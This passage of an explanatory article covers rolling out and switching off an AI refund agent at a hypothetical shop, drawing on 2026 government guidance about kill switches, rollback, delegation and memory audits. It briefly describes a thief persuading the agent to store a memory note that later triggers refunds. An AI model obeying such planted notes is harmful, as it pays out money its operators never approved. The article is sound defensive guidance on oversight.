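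The remaining assumption is that the other 95% of customers behave like the first 5%. Choosing the first customers at random supports that assumption, but doesn't account for changes over time. Thieves have more reason to attack an agent that pays refunds to every customer, and a trial in March is weak evidence about returns after Christmas. So the shop should keep checking a random 864 refunds a day after it extends the tool to everyone. If 0.35% of refunds were bad, the chance that two days of checks would find none is about one in 400.

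### What official guidance asks for

Governments published several guides to AI agents in 2026, all of which favour widening permissions gradually. Singapore released its guide to good practice on January 22, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, which calls it the first such framework in the world. IMDA revised the guide in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

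IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has, and which systems it can reach. GovTech limited all three with its coding agents. It started in October 2025 with its own employees, blocked connections to outside tools, and excluded critical systems. During that period, it built central logging and a way to approve outside tools. It then began extending the agents to programmers at other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

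The framework also recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, and blocking the others in software instead of telling the model not to use them. It recommends that companies be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop's $50 limit fits the second arrangement. IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

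In joint guidance released on April 30, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the US National Security Agency (2026) advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. At the shop, such software could set `refund.limit` to zero after a sudden jump in refunds, without waiting for a person. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

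In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice, which includes having ways to interrupt or halt agents. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard from June, places firmer requirements on Australian government agencies. They must set minimum requirements for kill switches, connect those switches to operational controls, and design fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks. They must also limit each agent to the information and tools it needs. The addendum recommends, but does not require, listing each agent's tools and keeping approvals for high-impact ones.

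The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that an international watchdog likewise wants financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

### What switching off leaves behind

The Australian standard's overview calls for kill switches and rollback that "restore the last known safe state". This is realistic for software and for data with a backup, but a payment or an email has left the shop's control. Once the change reaches the router, turning off refunds stops later calls and leaves everything the agent has already done:

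| What the agent has done | After the flag is off | What staff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a refund | The customer has the money | Ask for it back |
| Sent a message | The customer has read it | Send a correction |
| Deleted a record | The record is still missing | Restore it, if a copy exists |
| Saved a note in its memory | Later conversations can still use the note | Find the note and delete it |
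| Delegated or scheduled a job | The job may still run | Cancel it, if they know about it |

A correction may not be enough if the message created an obligation. If the agent promised a customer a refund in writing, the shop may have to pay it even though the agent can no longer issue refunds.

A note in an agent's memory can do harm long after it is written. Suppose a thief persuades a shop's agent to record that a certain customer is always entitled to a refund. The shop turns refunds off, fixes the fault it knows about, and turns them on again a week later. The agent then reads the note and starts paying the thief. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends deciding in advance what an agent may store and for how long, and giving staff a way to audit and purge its memory. Its rules for shutting an agent down permanently also require agencies to deal with the agent's memory, tools and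 logs, none of which a flag changes.

Once the flag is off, a scheduled refund will fail if it goes through the shop's router, which checks the flag when the job runs. But if the agent has already asked another company's system to collect a parcel, only a cancellation will stop the collection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see when an agent has passed work to others. They recommend giving each delegation an expiry time and recording who granted it.

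### What to build beforehand

The shop can make more of the agent's actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose each refund waits in a queue for an hour, and the program checks the flag again before it pays:

```
function release(refund):        # runs one hour after the agent's call
    if not flag("tool.issue_refund", refund.session):
        return hold_for_human(refund)
    return pay(refund)
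```

The queue normally holds about 720 refunds. If staff turn off refunds ten minutes after a fault starts, all 120 refunds from those ten minutes are still in the queue, and the shop loses nothing. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice an extra hour. The delay doesn't help with a fault that goes unnoticed for longer than an hour, such as a small rise in undeserved refunds.

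The shop can make some actions reversible without delaying them. The deletion tool can hide a customer's record for 30 days before erasing it. The agent can make goodwill payments in store credit, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it.

Staff also need logs that identify the affected cases. Suppose the agent issued about 480 refunds in 40 minutes and paid some customers twice, but only for orders bought with gift cards. If the log records each order's payment method and the flag values in force, staff can pick out the gift-card orders and release the rest. Otherwise they have to check all 480, and customers whose refunds were correct wait longer for their money.

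Finally, the shop needs a list of everything that is running, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs, with the flag values each one last read. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a "control tower", a central view of which agents are active. After turning off refunds, staff can use the list to find and end any session still using the old value.

The shop should test these preparations together before the agent pays its first real refund. Staff could have the agent issue 20 refunds to test accounts, save a few notes and schedule some jobs, and then turn the tool off halfway through. If they can't account for every refund, note and job, the agent isn't ready to pay customers without approval.
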